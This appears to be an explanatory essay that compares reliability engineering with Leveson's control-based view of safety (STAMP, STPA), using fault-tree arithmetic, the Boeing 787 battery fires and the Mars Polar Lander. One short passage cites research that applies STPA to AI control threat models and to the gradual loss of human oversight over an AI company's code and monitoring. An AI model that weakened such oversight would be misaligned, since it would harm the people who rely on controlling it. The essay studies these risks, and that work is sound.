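# Safety as component reliability or as control: why failure counts miss slow erosion

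## Background: reliability, safety and control

A chemical plant can make its product on schedule for years while releasing toxic material into the air. The plant is reliable because it does what its owners built it to do, but it is unsafe because people who live nearby breathe what it releases. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives this example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) to distinguish reliability from safety, which engineers often treat as the same property. If the toxic material leaves through a vent that works as designed, better pumps and longer-lasting valves will improve production but won't make the neighbours safer.

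Organisations can manage safety in two ways. They can estimate how often parts fail and try to make them fail less, or they can treat safety as a matter of control and check whether the rules, people, machines and feedback around a dangerous process still keep it within safe limits. For many systems, both approaches lead to the same repairs, but they lead to different conclusions about accidents in which every part worked and about dangers that build up over months or years.

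### The basic terms

A *component failure* occurs when a part, program or person does not do what its specification requires under the stated conditions. A pump that seizes while running at its rated pressure has failed. The stated conditions are essential to the definition. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say that the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

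*Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specification for a stated time under stated conditions. If 99 of every 100 pumps of one model run for a year at their rated pressure without failing, the model's one-year reliability is 0.99. Engineers also express reliability as the mean time between failures.

A *loss* is an outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide for practising engineers, includes death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of teaching slides, gives the loss for a chemical plant as death, illness or injury from exposure to toxic chemicals.

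The corresponding *hazard* is the uncontrolled release of those chemicals. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when conditions outside the system are bad enough. Here the outside condition is largely the weather, because the wind can carry the same release over empty land or over a town. A plant can therefore be in a hazardous state for a long time before anybody falls ill. The plant's designers cannot choose the wind and may have had no say in where the town stands, but they can do something about the release, which is the main reason Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses.

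They also warn engineers not to list failures as hazards. A hydraulic leak, a mistaken software requirement, or a procedure that does not fit the situation can cause a hazard, but only the leak is a failure in the sense above.

A *safety constraint* is a limit on system behaviour that must hold to prevent a hazard. Analysts write one by restating the hazard as something that must not happen, such as "toxic chemicals must not leave the plant". They usually add a fallback requiring somebody to detect any release and act to limit the harm.

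The *control structure* consists of the levels of people, organisations and machines that enforce the constraint, and the commands and feedback that connect them. At the plant, an automatic controller sets the valves and operators supervise the controller. A manager writes the operators' procedures, the company gives the manager a budget and a safety policy, and a regulator sets standards for the company. Instructions travel down this chain, while readings, incident reports and audit results travel back up. This feedback is easy to neglect. Leveson notes that a manager who has no way to learn that operators are ignoring an instruction has lost control of that part of the work, even if the instruction is good.

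One objection is that the plant's owners could write "no toxic release" into its specification. Every release would then count as a failure, and a plant that met its whole specification would be safe in that respect. Leveson separates requirements, which come from the plant's purpose, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of achieving it. This separation is partly a convention, and an engineer could classify the statements differently. Either way, somebody still has to do the harder work of recognising the hazard before it can be written down, and then working out what each valve, program and operator must do to prevent it. The specification for a single pump will not normally include that analysis.

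A component can fail without endangering anyone. On some old railway semaphores, a weight dropped the arm to the stop position if the cable broke, so poor cables would delay trains without putting them at risk. Extra reliability can also make an accident worse. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it may burst at a higher pressure and do more damage. An operator who departs from procedure is unreliable by definition, but may be preventing an accident. Following procedure can also be unsafe. Leveson's example is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear power station that had a serious accident in 1979, where operators followed the instructions from their training.

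### Two post-war traditions

Reliability engineering grew out of unreliable electronics. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* reports that between 60 and 75 per cent of the radio vacuum tubes in communications equipment were failing during the Second World War, and that the electronic gear on bombers ran for no more than 20 hours without trouble. According to *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering*, statistics and mass production made the new discipline possible, and the unreliable vacuum tube was the catalyst. The US Department of Defense set up a committee on the problem in 1950 and made it permanent two years later as the Advisory Group on the Reliability of Electronic Equipment. The group's 1957 report became the founding document of the field.

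The new discipline had a clear object and a way to measure progress. *Reliability Engineering*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, lists predictions of failure rates, test plans and maintenance strategies among the discipline's products. Reliability engineers install spare units in parallel, build in safety margins, and replace parts on a schedule before they wear out.

System safety came from the same military establishment at about the same time, but from people working on a different problem. Leveson (2003) describes its origins in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*. Between 1952 and 1966, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them, including 3,822 pilots. Pilots were usually blamed for the losses. Many flight engineers in the industry disagreed and argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft just as they built in performance.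 The term "system safety" may have first appeared in a 1954 seminar paper by one of these engineers, C. O. Miller.

Accidents with ballistic missiles settled the argument because there were no pilots to blame. Within 18 months of a fleet of 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during tests. In one silo accident, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it, not for lowering it again to drain the fuel. The first time a crew tried to lower one, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, when the missile fell and destroyed the silo. Other accidents in the programme had more familiar causes. A single hydraulic failure dropped a 120-ton door and killed five people, and some launches failed because workers had installed gyroscopes or electrical plugs the wrong way round. Investigators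 traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management.

The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962. A standard for the whole Department of Defense, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969. NASA concentrated on the safety of its industrial workers until 1967, when three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad. It then adopted much of the Air Force's approach.

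Methods have passed between the two traditions. Fault trees, the diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures, are now a standard tool of failure-based analysis, but engineers first developed them for complex programmes such as the Minuteman missile, the first weapon with a formal system safety programme. Reliability methods moved in the other direction, into nuclear safety. In the 1970s a large American commission produced WASH-1400, which MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability* calls, despite its weaknesses, the first serious safety analysis of such a complicated system. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines failure rates into an estimated chance of an accident, after Three Mile Island. NASA itself came to accept the method after the loss of the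 space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

The reliability tradition has a good record where conditions suit it, as Leveson and others have said. In civil aviation, engineers give each component a reliability target, chosen so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's permitted failure rate. Nuclear designers rely on several independent barriers (defence in depth). Leveson attributes the success of both largely to designs that change very slowly, so that the lessons of one accident still apply to the next generation of machines. Tight regulation also helps. She reports that when airlines adopted new technology, such as computerised flight controls and cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose (she gives no figures) and pilots began to make different kinds of error.

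### Safety as a control problem

Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, proposed treating the whole of risk management as a control problem. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how his research returned to control, where it had begun. His group started with control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records led them to study operators, then managers, and then law and regulation. By then they had useful models for people at each level but no adequate model of the whole.

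Rasmussen blamed this partly on the way universities divide the subject. Lawyers and political scientists study governments, organisational researchers study companies, psychologists study operators, and engineers study the machinery. Much of the research on management pays little attention to what an organisation does, and so treats running a hospital and running a chemical works as the same job. The levels also affect one another and change at different speeds. Technology changes faster than management, and legislation changes more slowly than either. Rasmussen's group also found that safety improvements based on a model of one part of a system often had little effect, because people adapted to them in ways nobody had predicted. He wanted researchers to take one type of hazard at a time and follow its control through every level, from the legislature to the physical process, including the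 everyday pressures that push work towards the edge of what is safe.

Leveson turned this line of thought into a model for engineers called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she introduced in 2004 and developed at length in the 2011 book. In STAMP, a loss happens because the control structure did not adequately enforce safety constraints, and the analyst's job is to find out why.

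Leveson's control view still includes the study of failures, although its supporters sometimes present it as a replacement. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson grants that models built on chains of events work well for failures of physical components and for relatively simple systems. Leveson and Thomas go further and describe the failure-chain model as a subset of STAMP, because inadequate control includes both broken parts and unsafe interactions between working parts.

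The *Challenger* accident shows what the extension adds. A rubber seal called an O-ring did not close a small gap in a booster joint, and hot gas escaped. A reliability engineer would reasonably ask how often such seals fail and at what temperatures. Leveson also asks why NASA chose a design that depended on the seal, and why evidence of erosion on earlier flights did not stop the launch. The answers are in flight reviews and databases. One database never recorded the known lack of an effective backup seal, an omission that no reliability figure for the rubber would have revealed.

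The remaining disagreement is mostly about numbers. An organisation can check a failure rate against experience and use it to choose between two repairs when its budget is limited. System safety relies more on qualitative analysis. Leveson concedes that quantities would be useful for ranking hazards, but says that they usually do not exist when designers make the decisions that matter, and that judgement is normally good enough at that stage. Her deeper objection is that reliability figures measure the chance of random failures, not the chance of an accident. Leveson and Thomas also deny that software and human errors follow the kind of probability distribution that such calculations need. A defender of reliability methods can accept most of this and still prefer an incomplete number to none. That seems right for a pump, but it is much less clear what the number would describe for a safety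 policy that a company has gradually stopped following.

### Other meanings of "control"

People who work on AI use the word "control" in two other senses. The "control problem" is the question of how humans could keep a system far more intelligent than themselves in check. "AI control" is research on how to use models that may be untrustworthy without letting them do serious harm.

Safety engineers mean something broader, which can include either subject. For instance, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examines a threat model from AI control with STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) look at the AI company around the model, including its code reviewers, monitoring systems and internal policies. They argue that the conditions for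 losing meaningful human control over a company's code and infrastructure can develop gradually, without any single dramatic failure.

The same thing could happen at the chemical plant. Suppose inspections get a little shorter each year, and the engineer who read the emissions log retires and is not replaced. Every pump still runs, the wind has been favorable, and the plant has recorded no failures or injuries. Which measurements would show that controls are slowly weakening when nothing has failed?

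## How failure rates become an estimate of risk

A reliability engineer at the chemical plant would list the ways each part can fail, work out which combinations of failures would let the chemicals escape, and estimate the probability of each failure. The engineer would then use these probabilities to calculate how often to expect a release, such as once in 10,000 years. The owners can compare that figure with a target or with the figure for another design. Engineers call this procedure probabilistic risk assessment. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions that let engineers multiply the probabilities.

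### From a list of failures to a probability

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every way each part could plausibly fail and trace the effects of each failure to the next level up and then to the whole system. A shut-off valve, for example, might stick closed, stick open or leak. Somebody notices if it sticks closed, because production stops, but sticking open has no effect until an operator needs to close it. Each row of the analysis normally covers one failure, which is a weakness because a plant with backups should need several failures at once before anything escapes.

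A fault tree shows which combinations of failures can cause an unwanted event. Engineers put that event at the top, ask what could directly cause it, ask the same about each cause, and stop when they reach events for which they have failure data. They join causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur and with an OR gate if any one is enough.

Aircraft makers use both failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). The FMEA starts from the parts and supplies events for the bottom of the fault tree, which starts from the hazard. Engineers still have to build the tree separately, and NASA's fault tree handbook has a section on why they cannot make one by combining FMEAs.

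If events A and B are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more likely, the gates correspond to these formulas:

- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

When both probabilities are small, the OR formula comes to almost exactly P(A) + P(B).

Suppose that pressure in the plant's tank surges about once a year, and that two shut-off valves stand one behind the other in the line to the open air. Either valve can prevent a release by closing, and each fails to close once in 1,000 demands. The AND formula gives the chance that both fail as 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. With one surge a year, chemicals would escape by this route about once in a million years. Suppose also that a pipe elsewhere in the plant has a one in 100,000 chance of bursting in any year. The OR formula gives a yearly chance of about 11 in a million for a release by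 either route. The pipe accounts for about nine-tenths of that risk, so a manager with money for one repair should replace the pipe.

According to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, engineers first reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. They can do this before they have any numbers. The plant has two minimal cut sets. One is the burst pipe alone, and the other is a surge together with the failure of both valves. A cut set with only one member deserves attention whatever its probability, because that single failure is enough to cause the top event.

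### Failures with a shared cause

The valves may not fail independently. If they come from the same manufacturer, they may share a design flaw. One technician may have reassembled both wrongly, or the same dirt in the line may jam them. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and they can defeat the purpose of installing a backup, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Guidance on modelling them goes back to the WASH-1400 study of 1975.

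The simplest way to include them is the beta-factor model. Engineers assume that some fraction of each valve's failures, written β, comes from causes that disable both valves together. The remaining failures are independent. If each valve fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the shared part contributes 0.0001 and the independent part contributes 0.00000081. Both valves therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as in the first calculation. By this estimate, the valves account for nine-tenths of the plant's risk, so the manager who replaced the pipe spent the money on the wrong part.

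Buying a third identical valve would hardly help. It would remove almost all of the independent part, but that part is less than one per cent of the total. The model is somewhat pessimistic because in it the shared cause disables every valve in the group, whereas a real one might leave the third working. A valve of a different make, maintained by a different crew, would help more if it lowered β.

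When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges how much a lapse at a power station has added to risk, its analysts raise the failure probability of the affected component and also the probability that the same lapse has disabled the component's backups. The NRC has found that the second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the estimated increase in risk.

β is much harder to establish than p. A company can test a valve thousands of times, but simultaneous failures are rare, so engineers often estimate β by using records from other plants or by scoring how much the two parts have in common. If the engineers had chosen 0.01 for β, they would have estimated that the same two valves fail together about once in 90,000 demands.

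### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a valve passes n tests without failing. Its true probability of failure per test, p, is probably not zero, but it cannot be very high either. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. If p were higher than that, fewer than five in 100 such series of tests would finish without a failure.

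By this rule, 3,000 demands without a failure support the claim that a valve fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers would need about 3 million demands on a pair of valves, with no joint failure, to directly support the claim that both fail together no more than once in a million demands. Testing the valves separately and multiplying their failure probabilities is much cheaper, so engineers do that instead, but separate tests give no information about causes that could make both valves fail together.

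Much stricter claims are impractical to support by testing. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once reduces this to 342 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test programs such as those that fly aircraft. They used a typical requirement for the field, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy of the program would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would leave the estimate of the failure rate very uncertain.

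They also considered whether engineers could shorten the test by repairing the program as they went and projecting the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on any given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the improvement continued at that pace, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but just finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years.

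A more promising idea was to copy the two-valve arrangement. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the computer acts on the majority answer. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the computer runs them once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

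Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test the assumption that versions fail independently. The average version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. This may be because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

Such experiments can show that fairly unreliable programs do not fail independently, but they cannot confirm that very reliable ones do. For example, if each version failed once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no shared failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

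Butler and Finelli's result applies to systems that cannot be tested much faster than they run in use. A system that takes one input a day, but that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so their testing cannot be sped up in this way. The result also does not show that any particular program is dangerous, because a program could be perfect and statistical testing still could not prove it. Butler and Finelli concluded that designers must either accept a less demanding reliability requirement or give up trying to demonstrate by experiment that a system meets the original one, and they found neither choice appealing.

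Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. The industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, it also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

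### Where failure rates work well

These problems are manageable for many physical parts. A manufacturer that has made millions of nearly identical relays under steady quality control, for customers who use them in similar ways, can calculate failure rates from a long record. Leveson (2015) writes in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that probability estimates cause little controversy when the design changes slowly, its uses are similar and there is enough historical data. It can also be reasonable to assume that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli accept this assumption for hardware faults in computers that have separate housings and power supplies, good electrical isolation and adequate shielding.

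In civil aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on how bad the outcome would be. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) sets out the scale in European guidance, which matches the draft American guidance that Boeing followed for its 787 airliner:

| Class of failure | Typical effect on people aboard | Permitted average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | Below 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
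| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

The scale gives designers a reason to spend most on preventing the worst outcomes, and it gives regulators something definite to question. A manufacturer cannot test a new aircraft for a billion hours, so it has to show that the aircraft meets the strictest target by combining the failure rates of its parts. The result depends on the fault tree being complete.

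In nuclear power, a group reviewing risk assessment advised the NRC that it could and should use fault trees and the related event trees more widely. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), followed that advice and became the standard reference.

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment put less weight on the final number than critics sometimes suppose. NASA's handbook presents the method mainly as an aid to decisions. It reports that the method has repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that some of the best safety engineers had missed, especially in combinations of common and nearly harmless events. According to the handbook, such combinations are often more damaging to safety than a single rare disaster.

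NASA's history supports the case for calculating risk. Early in the Apollo programme, the estimated chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was unacceptably low. This discouraged NASA, which relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until it changed its mind after *Challenger*. The Apollo estimate may well have been too pessimistic, but by dropping the method, NASA also lost a way to compare weaknesses.

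A ranking can be useful even if every probability in the tree is wrong by the same factor. It is less robust when only one assumption is wrong, as the pipe and the valves showed. Much of an assessment's value therefore depends on whether the analysts looked for shared causes and missing branches, and a reader cannot judge that from the total.

### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model overheated on an All Nippon Airways 787 climbing over Japan. The crew landed at Takamatsu, and four passengers suffered minor injuries during the evacuation. In both batteries, overheating cells had vented hot gas or smoke.

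Leveson cites these events as evidence against likelihood estimates. She reports that Boeing had assumed one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. The NTSB gives the same estimate and says that the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. The Japan Transport Safety Board calculates an observed rate of 4 in 100,000 flight hours, which is 400 times the estimate. Two events are a small sample, but if the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more in 52,000 hours would have been about one in 74,000.

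GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery, had no service record for the new cell. Its engineers used data from about 14,000 large industrial cells of similar construction, none of which had failed. They converted this record into a failure rate at a 60 per cent confidence level and adjusted it for the size of the cell. The Japanese investigators thought a confidence level of 90 or 95 per cent would have been appropriate.

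The choice of confidence level explains little of the error. With no failures on record, moving from 60 to 95 per cent raises the estimated rate by a factor of about 3.3, to roughly one event in 3 million hours, when the fleet was experiencing about one in 26,000. The use of industrial cells as the comparison probably mattered more. Fourteen thousand of them without a failure are good evidence about industrial cells but much weaker evidence about aircraft batteries, which go through changes in altitude and may be charged and discharged in a different pattern. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two environments.

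The assessment also underestimated what would happen after a cell failed. Boeing considered internal short circuits but assumed the worst result would be smoke from a single cell. It therefore focused its fire precautions on overcharging, the only cause of fire it had identified.

The assumption that one cell would not set off the others came largely from a 2006 test in which engineers drove a steel nail through one cell of a pre-production battery. That cell smoked, but its neighbours did not vent. The battery was not at its maximum operating temperature and had no ground wire connecting its case to the aircraft. When Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries, overheating spread in the two with a ground wire but not in the one without. American investigators found that overheating could spread even without the wire if the battery was at its maximum operating temperature.

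A supporter of probabilistic methods could fairly object that Boeing had departed from the method's own rules. The draft guidance it was using called for manufacturers to justify their assumptions, and to add a margin of caution where they could not. The NTSB recommended better checks on assumptions and data within the same kind of assessment, which is consistent with this view. Still, Boeing's authorised representatives and engineers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had missed the problem in several reviews. A precise target and a calculation that met it may have made the underlying assumptions seem more secure than they were.

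Boeing's redesign included a steel enclosure for the battery and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. Both are useful whatever the true failure rate is. Another 787 battery cell overheated at Narita in January 2014, bringing the total to three events in less than 250,000 flight hours. That rate was still more than 100 times the original estimate.

### When teams disagree

The 787 is one case, and a critic could have picked it because it went badly. Studies in which several teams assess the same system avoid that bias, since the system is not chosen for having had an accident. Leveson reports that such studies have found large differences in the accident frequencies the teams calculated. She does not say how large, so her summary supports only a general doubt about precision.

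The valve example suggests how competent people can disagree. One team sets β at 0.1 and another sets it at 0.01, both with some justification, and their results differ by a factor of nine even though they agree on how likely each valve is to fail. A team that leaves out the pipe, or uses failure data from a cleaner plant, will get yet another total. Agreement between the teams would not prove much either, because they could all have taken their data from the same handbook.

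Leveson also lists famous accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, in systems whose accident probability someone had estimated at one in a billion or less. This evidence is weaker because she does not give the period or the calculation behind each figure, and a list of accidents leaves out the systems for which low estimates were correct. She also complains more generally that there is very little scientific evidence that probabilistic risk assessments of complex systems are accurate. That complaint is harder to answer, because testing a prediction of one accident in 10,000 years takes a very long time.

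### What slow change does to the estimate

Suppose the chemical plant's engineers used the correct failure rates, and their assessment was right when they finished it: both valves did fail together once in 10,000 demands. The estimate can still become wrong later.

Failure rates can depend on maintenance, although engineers often treat them as fixed. A valve that sticks open stays that way until somebody tests it. If valves stick at a steady rate, the average chance that one will be stuck when needed is about half that rate multiplied by the time between tests. A company that lengthens the time between tests from six months to two years makes each valve four times as likely to fail on demand, even though the valves stick no more often.

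Wear has a similar effect. When the NTSB tested a 787 battery, one cell passed the early engine-start simulations and then grew hotter over later cycles as an electrical joint deteriorated. Butler and Finelli note that engineers need even more testing if a failure rate changes over time, because they have to estimate it separately for each period. Software does not wear out, but a program can fail more often if its inputs change.

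Independence can also decline. Suppose β was 0.1 when separate crews maintained the two valves. The company then merges the crews to save money, and β rises to 0.3. Now both valves fail together about three times in 10,000 demands, even if each one fails exactly as often as before. (The same economies can weaken several layers of protection together.)

The engineers also assume that people operate the plant as modelled. Leveson cites Rae and Nicholson, who found that a real system can diverge significantly from its model and that safety measures may become less effective over time. Operators might start to bypass one of the two valves because it keeps closing when it shouldn't and stopping production. The fault tree would still show two valves under an AND gate, but only one would be in use, so one surge in 1,000 would cause a release.

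Good engineers update the model. Nuclear analysts periodically recalculate the figures for common-cause failures, and the NRC adjusts component probabilities when it identifies a lapse. But someone has to discover the change first, and the bypassed valve won't appear in the failure records because it has not failed. Accidents in which every component works will never enter the calculation. To learn about the bypass, the engineers need a manager who asks how the operators run the plant, and operators who are willing to answer.

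## How a control structure keeps a system safe, and how losses occur when nothing fails

An analyst who treats safety as a control problem would start by asking who or what keeps the pressure down in the chemical plant's tank, what they can do to change it, and what information they get about it. The bypassed valve matters to this analyst because the operators have changed how the plant controls its pressure.

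STAMP's basic unit of analysis is the control loop, like the one in a thermostat or an autopilot. STAMP applies the same loop to people and organisations.

### One control loop

Consider the automatic doors of a metro train. Their control loop has five parts:

- The *controller* is a program on the train.
- Its *control actions* are commands to open or close the doors.
- The *controlled process* is the movement of the doors, with passengers passing through them.
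- *Feedback* comes from sensors that measure wheel speed, the train's position and pressure on the door edges.
- The *process model* is a set of stored values for whether the train has stopped, which side the platform is on and whether the doorway is clear.

The program applies its rules to these stored values and sends a command. Motors move the doors, sensors report the result, and the program updates the values. When the controller is a person, the process model is what that person believes about the situation, and the rules are procedures and habits.

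Each link can go wrong while every part meets its specification. Suppose the driver brakes hard on wet rails and the wheels lock. The sensors correctly report that the wheels have stopped turning, so the program records that the train has stopped and opens the doors while the train is still sliding. The process model can also be wrong even when every sensor reading is accurate. If the program takes the platform side from the timetable and a signaller diverts the train to another track, the doors may open on the wrong side. A rule can be incomplete. For example, "open when the train stops" would also open the doors when the train stops in a tunnel. The door edges may detect anything as thick as a finger, as their specification requires, and still close on the thin strap of a bag whose owner is on the platform.

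Leveson and Thomas describe two landings that went wrong because of thrust reversers. Reversers help to slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed indicate a landing. On one very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, the reversers stayed locked, and the aircraft ran off the end. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight switches did not register the landing, and the reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. Both the software and the pilots had a wrong process model, since the software treated the aircraft as airborne and the pilots assumed the reversers would deploy.

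Missing feedback can look like a reliability problem. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals in real aircraft did not. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft comes to a stop, so they pressed the pedals longer and harder to brake. Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the software so that pilots can feel the aircraft stop, rather than buying stronger pedals or training pilots to be gentler.

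### Levels of control

A railway has levels of control like those of the chemical plant, and each level forms a loop with the one below. The driver supervises the door program, so the driver's controlled process is the program and the doors together. The regulator's controlled process is the whole railway company.

Some constraints have to be enforced at a higher level because nobody lower down has the information or authority to enforce them. If every airline chose its own routes and landing times, they might all try to land at Heathrow at five o'clock. The airspace would then be dangerous even if each flight were well run. Air traffic control keeps the aircraft apart, sometimes by giving a flight a worse route than the airline would have chosen.

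A separate chain of control covers design. The door manufacturer has to tell the railway what its engineers assumed about maintenance and use, and the railway has to report how the doors behave in service. If either doesn't, the two organisations can be working from different assumptions about the doors.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson connects the loop to three ideas from management. A controller has a *responsibility*, such as keeping trains with faulty doors out of service. Its *authority* is the set of control actions it can take. *Accountability* depends at least partly on feedback to the level above. A controller can easily have some of these without the others. A depot manager may be responsible for faulty doors but have no authority to cancel a departure, or may have the authority but receive the fault reports a week late.

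Analysts can also use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. Leveson and Thomas do this for an aircraft's brakes. The brake control unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs wheel speeds to detect one. The flight crew has to switch the unit off if it malfunctions, so the crew needs its fault reports. The same reasoning works for a director responsible for a factory's safety, although the feedback the director needs may be harder to write down.

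Drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. A controller may lack the information it needs to choose its commands, feedback may go to somebody who cannot act on it, or two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same equipment. The arrows show only that a channel should exist, so the rest of the analysis examines how people might not obey the commands or send the reports.

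### Unsafe control actions and the steps of STPA

An *unsafe control action* is a command that creates a hazard in one of four ways. The controller can:

- give a command that creates a hazard
- withhold a command that is needed to prevent one
- give a command too early, too late or in the wrong order
- apply a continuous command for too long or too short a time.

STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, uses these four possibilities as a checklist. It has four steps:

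1. Define the losses, hazards and safety constraints.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Go through each control action and identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect.

For the train doors, the loss is death or injury to a passenger. There are three hazards: a door is open while the train is moving or where there is no platform (H1), a door presses on or traps somebody (H2), and passengers cannot leave in an emergency (H3). The constraints simply reverse them. With the control structure already drawn, the third step produces a table like this:

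| Kind of unsafe control action | "Open doors" | "Close doors" |
|---|---|---|
| Given | On the side away from the platform (H1) | While somebody is in the doorway (H2) |
| Withheld | When passengers need to escape a fire (H3) | Before the train leaves (H1) |
| Wrong time or order | Before the train has stopped (H1) | After the train has started to move (H1) |
| Too long or too short | Motor stops before the gap is wide enough to get through (H3) | Motor keeps pushing after the door meets a person (H2) |

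No command in the table is unsafe in itself. The doors are meant to open, and the hazard comes from the circumstances, so an analyst has to write those circumstances into every cell.

The fourth step is to look for causes. The doors might open before the train has stopped because the wheels are sliding, which suggests a requirement to measure the train's speed by some means other than its wheels. The doors might stay shut during a fire because a motor has failed, or because the program has sent the command but the cable has burned through. This step therefore includes ordinary component failures. The doors might also stay shut because the designers, trying to prevent H1, wrote the program so that it never opens them away from a platform.

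The rule behind that last cause prevents people from falling onto the track, but it also traps them if the train catches fire in a tunnel. The designers could let the driver release the doors once the train has stopped, but the release would be a new control action and need its own row in the table.

STPA can begin before anyone has chosen a motor or a sensor. Leveson and Thomas say that one controller, one control action and one controlled process are enough to start with, whereas an FMEA needs a list of parts. The table prompts an analyst to ask when a closed door would be dangerous, but it still depends on the analyst to think of cases such as a fire.

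### Software that followed its requirements

NASA's Mars Polar Lander used descent engines to slow down before reaching the surface. Its software had to shut them off as soon as the spacecraft landed, which very sensitive sensors on its legs detected. According to Leveson and Thomas, the sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was expected behaviour, but the software requirements did not include it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had started it early to spread the processor's work more evenly. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the ground.

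In STPA's terms, the software gave the command to shut off the engines too early because its process model was wrong. The sensors behaved as expected and the program met its requirements. A more reliable processor would have carried out the same command, and so would three processors running the same program and voting on the output.

### The Shell Moerdijk explosion

At 22:48 on 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. A vessel connected to it exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed as far as 800 metres away, and the blast and burning catalyst pellets injured two contractors working opposite the unit.

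The Dutch Safety Board published its investigation report in 2015. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson used the Board's findings to reanalyze the accident with CAST, which applies STAMP to past losses. She calls the report much better than most, but it left many of her questions unanswered, and she had to infer much of Shell's control structure. Her analysis is therefore better evidence of what people did than of why Shell's management allowed it.

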